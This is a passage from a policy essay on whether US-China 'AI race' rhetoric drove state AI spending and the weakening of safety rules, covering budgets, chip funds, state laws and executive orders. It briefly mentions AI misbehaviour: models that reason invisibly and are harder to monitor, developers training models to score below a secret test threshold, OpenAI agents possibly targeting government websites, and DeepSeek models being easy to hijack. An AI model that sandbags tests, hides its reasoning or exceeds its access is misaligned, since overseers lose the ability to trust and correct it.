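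In biotechnology, Congress found it easier to restrict than to spend, contrary to the coalition argument that talk of a race will favour spending over restrictions. The restrictions needed almost no public money, their costs came later and fell largely on Chinese firms, and legislators had softened them for the American companies that would have objected most.

The commission now says that China is "actively running the NSCEB's playbook". But it also says that China has prioritised biotechnology for 20 years, so the commission's 2025 report is very unlikely to have given Beijing the idea. If Chinese officials read the report closely, though, they will have found a stated American aim of slowing China down.

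### When a security motive helps everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a state acting for its own security can make others safer too, if they face the same danger. Their example is a government that fears someone will use AI to help make a biological weapon. It might require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders more strictly. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but rules that stop a terrorist from getting help in America also protect China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this "positive linkage", and contrast it with cases in which states define each other as the threat.

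They treat Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. They argue that states first gave up these weapons for national reasons and negotiated the convention afterwards, and that America's attempt to stop the weapons spreading to its adversaries lowered the absolute risk of attack. The first claim is roughly right, though Britain's draft treaty came before Nixon's announcement. The second is doubtful for the first twenty years, when the Soviet Union secretly expanded the largest biological weapons programme in history despite having joined the convention. It is more convincing for the rest of the world, since nearly every country has joined, very few have tried to build such weapons since, and no government now defends having them.

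They conclude that the effect depends less on whom a state wants to protect than on how it describes the threat and what it then does. The biotechnology commission's proposals support this. Its biosafety standards would protect Chinese people as well as Americans, while its supplier ban would help Americans, if anyone, at China's expense.

The description of the threat does not explain which proposals governments carried out, though. Nixon faced the same rival when he gave up biological weapons as when he kept chemical ones, and the commission's warnings about China applied equally to the supplier ban that passed and the investment fund that did not. How much governments had to give up or spend explains those choices better. Biological weapons were worth little to a nuclear power, and the supplier ban required little federal spending. After the anthrax letters killed five people and shocked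 the country, Congress was willing to spend much more, so a frightening enough event can make a government accept a larger expense.

The lack of verification did not stop the United States from giving up its biological weapons, but it allowed the Soviet Union to cheat at little risk and Soviet officials to believe that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon could accept this because nuclear weapons protected the United States if he was wrong about the Soviet Union. A government that thought the weapon it was giving up might be decisive would have no such protection, and would want to inspect the other side's laboratories first.

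## Has the race framing raised state investment in AI?

American officials and companies talked about an AI race for years before the government spent much on AI. The Pentagon asked Congress for about $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024, Transformer reports. The request more than doubled, but the National Security Commission on AI had called in 2021 for a fivefold rise. The 2024 request was about 0.03% of federal spending, compared with 4.4% for NASA at the height of Apollo. In 2023 Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Congress did not close that gap, either because it did not believe him or because it did not think doing so was its job.

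The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, plus a tax credit. Its supporters often talked about competing with China, but they could also point to a chip shortage that had stopped production at car plants, and to the risk that China might invade Taiwan, which made nearly all the most advanced chips. They made much the same case for the law's other half, which authorized large increases in research funding, but Congress mostly did not provide the money. The law set a target of about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2024, and the foundation got about $9 billion. Chip companies and state governors lobbied for the factories, which probably explains the difference better than the argument about competing with China.

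In March 2025 President Trump called the CHIPS Act "horrible" and asked Congress to scrap it. Four months later his administration published its AI action plan, "Winning the Race".

### The Pentagon's request for 2027

In April 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, asked for far more money. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy.

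| Item | Request | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | Lessons from recent wars |
| "Sovereign AI infrastructure" (mostly government-owned computing) | $46.0 billion | Strategic advantage, and the waste in buying chips piecemeal |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| AI "pace setting projects" | $0.5 billion | Staying ahead of adversaries |

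The $46 billion is about 25 times the entire AI request for 2024, though the two figures cover different things. The money would buy computing centres at home and abroad, and containers of computing equipment for use in the field. MeriTalk counts $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including the $46 billion. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found that the part of the $46 billion for buying equipment received no funding in 2025 or 2026.

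The request is weak evidence that the race framing caused this large increase. The officials who wrote it mentioned staying ahead of adversaries only for the smallest item. For the $46 billion, they promised an "enduring strategic advantage" but gave more space to the inefficiency of buying scattered clusters of chips, a concern any large company might have about its own computers.

The other reason for the request was war. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's comptroller, told reporters that "drone warfare is rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield" (DefenseScoop, 2026), and the Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) linked the request to weapons that American forces were using against Iran. The Pentagon's Maven system helped planners choose more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026 (Späth, *The Great AI Game*, 2026). In tests, a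 team of 20 people using Maven had matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000 who did the same job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A military with that experience would want more computing power even if China had no AI industry.

The Pentagon may not get the $102.5 billion soon. It put the whole sum into a special $350 billion package, which Republicans hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget bills by a simple majority. By 12 November 2026, when Trump urged senators to pass the package before Democrats took control of Congress in January, the House had adopted a plan with only $60 billion for defence and the Senate had not voted on one (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate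 appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). A few days later Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was "out of time" (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*).

Senators had meanwhile moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their version of the ordinary defence budget, which was not yet law either. The summary in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* lists $47.2 billion for extra munitions, almost exactly what the Pentagon had wanted from the package, and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, for which the Pentagon had wanted $53.6 billion. It also lists $9.4 billion for missile defence and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. These four items add up to roughly $69 billion, so there was probably little or nothing left for the AI computing centres. This is only an estimate, because the Pentagon's and the senators'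 lists do not match item by item.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first among the adversaries it cites to justify the spending. It also says that the year's military operations exposed how thin American munitions stocks were, and it puts most of the money toward that shortage.

### What the government announced and companies paid for

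Stargate, the most famous American AI investment of 2025, was to be privately funded. At the White House on 21 January, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced that the companies and their investors planned to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Trump offered help with permits and electricity.

Private spending has since grown faster than any public budget. The four technology companies that planned to spend $320 billion in 2025 forecast early in 2026 a combined total of around $650 billion for 2026, most of it for AI. That total is about 14 times the Pentagon's $46 billion.

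Some public money reaches AI companies through the tax system. A law of July 2025 let firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which greatly benefits companies buying large numbers of chips. Congress passed it as part of a general tax cut that would probably have gone through without the race framing. AI budgets therefore understate US government support for AI, but the tax support they leave out is the part least attributable to that framing.

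In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan-style programme for AGI, but two years later Congress had not created or funded one. Some of the people who warned most loudly about China had opposed the idea. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, writing with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argued that an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would give China a reason to sabotage it. There was also less need for a government laboratory, since the four companies were on course to spend as much as the original Manhattan Project cost, something over $30 billion in today's money, about every three weeks.

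In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". The order opened by describing a race for dominance in AI, and it directs the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into an AI system for scientific research. A president cannot appropriate money by order, and in December the department announced about $320 million for the mission, roughly 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost. The mission's aim also differs from the commission's, because the laboratories are to use AI for problems such as fusion energy and new materials, not to build AGI.

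### Spending without much talk of a race

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI. About €50 billion was to be public money, and companies had already pledged the rest. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. She said in Paris that "the AI race is far from over", describing a race to catch up in industry rather than a contest with an enemy. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had just announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in France and compared it to the American Stargate project. European leaders were responding to Stargate, but they seem to have done so for fear of losing business.

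Canada offers a cleaner comparison because its government says little about winning. In April 2024 it promised 2.4 billion Canadian dollars (about US$1.8 billion) for AI, mostly for computing power and mostly over five years. The American economy is some 13 times larger, so the same effort there would cost about $4.7 billion a year. Around that time the United States was requesting $1.8 billion a year for military AI and roughly $3 billion for civilian AI research, or about $4.8 billion in total. These figures are rough, and the two countries' AI budgets cover different things. Still, relative to the size of its economy, Canada planned to spend about as much as the United States, whose government often talked about competition with China.

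India approved a five-year AI programme worth about $1.25 billion in March 2024 under the slogan "AI for All". The largest part was for shared computing power that start-ups and universities could rent cheaply.

Späth thinks the race framing can lead such countries to spend badly. He accepts that the United States and China are in a real contest for first place, but argues that other countries are in a different one. Open models have repeatedly caught up with the best closed ones within months, so a middle power can get AI that is good enough without building its own frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time). In his view, most states are competing for a lead they cannot win when they should be choosing whom to depend on and on what terms. If he is right, the framing might change what a state buys without changing how much it spends. His advice depends on open models continuing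 to catch up, which he says could stop.

### What set off China's spending?

China was funding its chip industry before Americans talked about an AI race. In 2014 its government published a plan to build up the industry and created an investment fund of about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion at the time). The table lists later steps alongside American events that might have prompted them.

| Date | In the United States | In China |
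|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Google's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul | |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two papers on AI policy and research | |
| July 2017 | | The New Generation AI Development Plan |
| 2018–2019 | Restrictions on the companies ZTE and Huawei | A second chip fund, 204 billion yuan |
| October–November 2022 | Broad chip controls, then ChatGPT | |
| March–May 2024 | | The premier announces "AI+", and a third chip fund of 344 billion yuan follows |
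| November 2024 | A commission proposes a Manhattan Project for AGI | |
| January 2025 | New global chip rules | A 60 billion yuan fund for AI |
| July–August 2025 | "Winning the Race" | The full AI+ initiative |
| March 2026 | | The 15th Five-Year Plan |

Some analysts credit AlphaGo with starting China's push into AI and others credit American trade restrictions, according to the encyclopaedia article *Artificial intelligence industry in China*. AlphaGo fits the timing of China's 2017 AI plan better, since the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei came later, though Washington had stopped Intel from supplying some Chinese supercomputers in 2015. Two professors who had advised on the plan told *The New York Times* that the AlphaGo match was a "Sputnik moment" for China. *This is China's Sputnik moment* (Meng, 2023), a study of how Chinese officials and companies talk about AI, found that their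 language was becoming more similar.

The American papers of 2016 may also have influenced Chinese planners. They dealt mainly with research and the public good, but one included charts showing that Chinese scientists had begun to publish more on deep learning than Americans did. Chinese planners who read it would have learned that the US government was comparing the two countries' research output.

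### How Beijing used security language

Zeng (2021) argues in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. It can draw on an old anxiety about technological weakness and on the Party's concern for its own survival, and rivalry with the United States has strengthened both.

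Securitization theory mostly treats voters and parliaments as the audience, but in China the central government needs to persuade local officials, because it sets broad goals and leaves provinces and cities to pay for much of the industry. Those officials care a great deal about growth and promotion. After China's 2017 AI plan, Tianjin announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan (about $16 billion) and Shanghai announced one of 10 billion yuan.

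Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre, estimated in 2019 that Chinese public spending on AI research in 2018 was in the low billions of dollars, about the same as American spending. They were fairly confident that it was below the tens of billions that some Americans had claimed. The plan certainly led local officials to promise funding, but it led to less spending than those promises suggested. Many of them probably already wanted new industries and found that labelling projects "AI" got them approved, much as invoking China does in Washington.

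Zeng's study is still the best evidence that security language about AI has mobilised a state's resources, but in that case Beijing directed the language at its own officials. Zeng also warns that this language could turn China inward and towards technological nationalism, harming the industry it was meant to help.

### Words, controls and surprises

China's response to American rhetoric is hard to separate from its response to American export controls and products. China's chip funds offer one way to do so. In yuan, the second fund was 47% larger than the first and came just after the American measures against ZTE and Huawei. The third was 68% larger than the second and came after the export controls of October 2022. Beijing would have kept investing without the restrictions because it had missed its own self-sufficiency targets, but the pace quickened after each round of them.

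China's spending also seems to reflect a fear of losing its chip supply more than a race to AGI. Its third chip fund is nearly six times the size of its 2025 AI fund, and Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state race to AGI would require.

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, found that ChatGPT made Chinese officials anxious about falling behind and about what such a system might say to Chinese citizens. The government acted on both concerns, and one result was a set of rules for generative AI meant to protect domestic stability.

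China's premier announced the AI+ initiative in March 2024, before Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, the Manhattan Project proposal or Trump's election, so it did not begin as a response to them, although the full version came out a month after Trump's Action Plan. It is harder to tell what prompted the January 2025 AI fund. The fund appeared two months after the Manhattan Project proposal and within days of the new global chip rules, and either could have sped it up.

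### Is the race a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has warned that the American story of a race to lasting dominance could become self-fulfilling. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes how this could happen. American companies tell Washington that whoever leads in AI will rule over everyone else for good, and Beijing hears this too. If Chinese leaders believe it and know that they are behind, they have to catch up by any means or stop everybody, perhaps by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Americans then point to the Chinese effort as proof that they were right.

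Werner's evidence does not quite fit this argument. She lists China's third chip fund, new tax incentives for research and limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. She describes all of these as retaliation for American export controls, which would make sense even if no American had ever mentioned a race.

The same is true of other versions. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, which the research firm Rhodium Group summarises on its website, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures feed each other. It also attributes industrial policies and multibillion-dollar investments to a general feeling in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms that the contest is zero-sum. The snowball effect is easier to trace than the feeling because the rules and funds have dates. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, and Alvin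 Wang Graylin argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that nobody could win an AI arms race, and that American restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own alternatives. This argument also relies mainly on the effect of the restrictions.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the best reason for thinking that the words matter anyway. Xiao writes that the framing is "not merely rhetorical", because it leads policymakers to see even precautionary measures as hostile. A rule against selling certain chips could be a narrow step to keep them out of missiles or the start of a campaign to keep China poor. Officials in Beijing have to decide which, and they judge partly by American speeches about dominance. If so, the words and the controls cannot be cleanly separated, because Beijing uses one to interpret the other. Xiao offers no spending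 figures to test this.

Some analysts would say the race framing did not draw China into the race, because China was already in it. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces AGI in Chinese policy from a research goal in the 2017 plan to local pilot projects from 2020 and a formal classification of its subfields in Shanghai in 2025. The Chinese term translates loosely, so this may be evidence of an interest in versatile AI more than of a race for supremacy. Either way, the pilots began before talk of AGI had spread in Washington, which weakens the case that American race framing prompted them. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the race is real, evidently believed in 2024 that the CCP had not yet mobilized, since he wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP mobilizes" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

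The prediction that China will race could still come true. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. If Ng is right, Beijing's restraint comes partly from a shortage of chips and capital, and would be a poor guide to its behaviour once Chinese factories can make enough good chips.

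### The year that comes closest to a test

Chinese and American government budgets do not support the view that race talk drives spending. Bank of America estimated in June 2025 that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, of which the government would supply up to 400 billion, or about $56 billion. The US government budgeted far less for AI, although American officials talked far more about a race to AGI. However, the Chinese state pays for a large share of most industries, so AI is not a special case.

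The year that comes closest to isolating the effect of the framing is 2021, when talk of a race grew louder and relatively little else changed. The National Security Commission on AI published its final report that March, warning about China and calling for much more money. ChatGPT did not exist, the broad chip controls were more than a year away, and Russia had not yet launched its full invasion of Ukraine.

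The Pentagon's next AI request, published in May, was about $874 million, hardly more than the year before. Most of that budget was ready before the commission reported, but the following year's request was still only $1.1 billion. The request reached $1.8 billion in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release and a year of war in Ukraine. The Senate did pass an early version of the chip subsidies in June 2021, but that was during the chip shortage.

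The Chinese government did not act that year as if it were in a race. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI policy, and a crackdown on the country's technology companies followed. In April 2021, a month after the commission's report, regulators fined Alibaba, one of China's largest investors in AI, $2.8 billion for abusing its position in online shopping.

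Since late 2022, the chip controls, ChatGPT, the private spending boom and two wars have all pushed state AI budgets up, as the race framing would, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to the framing.

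## Has the race framing weakened transparency and safety rules at home?

Repealing a rule costs a government almost nothing, so race rhetoric could lead governments to drop safety rules even when it doesn't increase their spending. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this has happened. He says some governments delay or weaken safety rules, planning to "win first, tidy up later", because they think moving a month faster protects a country better than the rules would. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice".

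### Speed as security

Opponents of AI rules at home have a serious national security argument. Rules made in Washington bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If AI that can find flaws in software is coming anyway, the country that gets it first can repair its own systems first. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators that AI posed grave threats to national security, but that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. OpenAI told the White House that year that state laws might undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models.

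Abiri argues that giving up rules to gain a lead makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules would slow companies enough to matter, and arriving first with few rules leaves the country safer overall.

On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But these voters may not notice the differences that matter to a hacker. American companies also had about ten times as much computing power for AI as Chinese ones, and attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. The best Chinese models were still some months behind in December 2026, and anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development soon will value a lead of a few months highly.

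His evidence on how much rules burden companies is more mixed. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, which cut the average wait for authorisation by 40%. The median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and deadlines, but that is still longer than the lead he thinks an AI company can expect. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help their market grow, but that market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, not AI.

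China's rules complicate the arguments of both sides. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer certain AI services to the public. Abiri reports that the assessment held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months, a long delay in this industry. But Chinese regulators had already dropped a stricter draft with blanket licensing, apparently to help developers, and 11 companies had approval within a month of the final rules taking effect. Beijing, too, seems to have given up a little regulation, while keeping the controls on political content that matter most to the Party.

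He is more persuasive on security. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safeguards gains only a brief advantage, but the danger lasts because criminals inside that country can use its models to help them write malware or handle a pathogen.

All this concerns whether deregulation is wise. Abiri's evidence that race talk caused it is mostly what politicians and companies said, and they may have had other reasons for wanting it. American governments made enough decisions on AI between 2024 and 2026 to allow a comparison of the speeches with what happened.

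### A veto and a repeal

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. It would have made developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI opposed it, arguing partly that AI's importance to national security made it a federal matter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but in his veto message he disagreed that California had no role in addressing AI's security risks. He objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size instead of by how people used them. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor would want to keep them there regardless of competition with China.

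Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this in 2024, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump's revocation order also cancelled more than 70 other Biden actions, on subjects from climate to immigration. A new president from the other party would probably have dropped the AI order even if the US had no rival abroad.

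The White House made the race argument three days after the revocation, saying the order's requirements had threatened "American technological leadership". The following week, after DeepSeek's new model shook the stock market, David Sacks wrote that Trump had been right to rescind an order that hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks was defending a decision Trump had already made, but his argument may have made the order harder to bring back.

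### The states go ahead

Congress provided a fairer test of the race argument. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. Supporters warned that without the ban America would lose the AI race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Hardly any senators denied that there was a race. But Republican governors did not want to lose their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians, whose voices AI can copy. An attempt to put a similar ban into that year's defence bill also failed.

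On 11 December Trump tried an executive order instead. He wrote that the country was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, and that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. A president cannot repeal state laws, but he told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it found too burdensome.

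A podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare, *Rapid Response on the AI Preemption Executive Order*, discussed the order alongside Trump's decision that same week to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. If the race drove both decisions, it is hard to see why a Californian reporting rule would endanger America's lead but selling China better chips would not. Commercial interests explain both decisions more easily, since technology companies had lobbied for each.

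The table lists the main state bills on frontier AI. The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of the Illinois law from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Bill | Main duties for the largest developers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, a way to shut models down, yearly outside audits | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
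| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The governors of New York and Illinois signed their laws after Trump's order, despite the threat of lawsuits. The order may have discouraged other states or made these laws milder, but that is hard to show. SB 53 was already milder than SB 1047 when Newsom signed it, exactly a year after his veto and more than two months before Trump's order. Experts Newsom convened after the veto had recommended focusing on transparency.

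US states may resist the race argument partly because competing with China isn't their job. This fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's finding that an institution's mandate shapes how it talks about security. Even the White House did not apply its policy consistently. In May 2026, Semafor reported that the White House had given OpenAI approval to seek state regulation.

### An order delayed by twelve days

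One White House decision shows the influence of the race argument. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Officials then drafted an order that would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners.

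On 21 May, Trump called off a ceremony with technology executives a few hours before he was due to sign an order to rein in AI. He told reporters that America was "leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026).

Some sources gave other reasons for the postponement. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said the president "just hates regulation". Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had all spoken to him in the hours before. *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites some sources who said several chief executives could not attend the signing. Fortune (2026) reported that the industry was also divided, as Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated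 that they favoured the voluntary system.

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write that Sacks reportedly warned the president that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and give China the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order, but they accept that a 90-day wait has a real drawback and doubt that the government has enough staff to test every model in time. They cite an observation that developers had recently released six models in three months.

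How far a review sets a developer back depends on the pace of progress. If capabilities double every six months, a pace Abiri mentions, competitors' models become about 40% more capable during a 90-day review and about 12% more capable during a 30-day one. But the developer keeps researching its next model while the review delays the release of the finished one.

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The order shortened that period and slightly changed which officials take part, but otherwise closely matched the May draft. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, concluded in the firm's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and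 Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

The argument about China may have delayed the order by twelve days and shortened its review window, but the fear of hackers that had prompted the order prevailed. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats the signing as a large change of direction, which it was for an administration that had begun by cancelling Biden's order.

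Race talk may have done more to limit what officials proposed in the first place. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials had publicly compared the planned system to the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a drug. But both the May draft and the signed order ruled out any mandatory licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe voluntary cooperation as the ceiling of this administration's AI policy. However, a president who simply opposed regulation would have set the same limit, and nobody outside the White House can tell how much competition with China shaped Trump's view.

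### Open to the government, closed to the public

The language of national security can also create oversight. Biden's order was mostly addressed to government agencies, according to *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. But it also used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report to the Commerce Department on their largest models, including how they protected them from theft. This requirement covered only models above a size that no known model had then reached. Congress did not have to vote, because Biden could present the information as necessary for national defence. The order's critics thought this stretched a law about production too far. Without the security argument, developers would probably have had no binding federal duty to report.

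The public could not see those reports. American measures differ in whether they require companies to be open with the government, the public or an auditor the company pays.

| Measure | Who learns what |
|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order, now revoked | The Commerce Department received reports on training and safety tests |
| Trump's June 2026 order | Security agencies may get early access to models, and their tests are classified |
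| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Anyone can read the safety frameworks, and state officials receive incident reports |
| The September 2026 White House Accord | Company boards and outside auditors check safety controls |

Trump's order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models are powerful enough for the order to cover. Officials finished the framework for testing them by the 1 August 2026 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Members of Congress criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system and pointed out that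 outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published test would show hostile hackers which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But the agencies could keep the test questions secret and still publish the rules, such as how long a review lasts and what happens if a model fails.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the White House's AI framework publicly. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. They also told him that more public debate would help America keep "its lead over China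 in the AI race". Krebs and Jackson's theory of rhetoric would predict this argument, since people who wanted more openness felt they had to present it as a way of winning.

The race framing seems to affect who receives information from AI companies more than whether the companies have to provide it. Federal officials describe AI as a contest with China, and companies' reports go to defence and intelligence agencies. State legislators talk more about public safety, and their laws require companies to publish information. Incentives could produce the same pattern without the framing, because intelligence agencies usually keep what they learn secret, while a state without such agencies has more use for publicity.

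### An accord with a deadline

By September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Trump refused, citing competition with China, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). All three companies had talked of a global contest when they asked for favourable policies in 2025, and Trump was now using the same argument to refuse a measure they wanted. This resembles Snyder's account of coalitions whose myths outlast their purpose, though Trump had his own dislike of regulation and his view of China did not depend on the companies.

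Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. OpenAI had said that month that its agents might have targeted government websites. Such an embarrassing incident gives companies and governments reasons to promise more care, whatever China is doing.

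The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the 31st, and to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies.

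Biden had obtained a similar agreement without making a race the main public reason. In July 2023 seven companies gave him voluntary commitments, some of which called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported that these did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The two presidents described AI very differently but began with much the same kind of agreement, which supports the view that framing matters little. Their policies may still diverge. Biden added binding reporting requirements three months later. Trump's officials were considering making their accord legally binding when the companies signed it, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. However, a draft order for a self-regulatory body had already stalled that summer, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

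### Institutes with new names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

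The British institute kept working on the risk that people might lose control of AI. It has funded research on alignment, and in December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute narrowed its work on social harms when it was renamed, but left its technical research largely intact. It described threats that could come from criminals or from the technology itself, which is closer to risk logic than to a race with China.

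The American change was sharper. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned his department's institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that Biden's officials had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". This reversed a common complaint from Biden's critics, who often accused the industry of using security as an excuse to avoid rules. Lutnick told the centre to examine foreign AI systems and to guard against unnecessary foreign regulation of American ones.

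The centre's publications also changed. In late 2024 the old institute and its British partner published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2025 the centre published a long evaluation which found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American ones, were easier to hijack and repeated Chinese government narratives. These findings may all have been accurate, but they also served a government that wanted other countries to buy American technology.

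However, the government continued to test American models. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with frontier developers to test their models before release, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. The centre kept doing much of the institute's technical work after "safety" was dropped from its name. Whether it calls the work safety or security, a government has reason to know what its own companies' models can do to its computers.

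### The Pentagon and Anthropic

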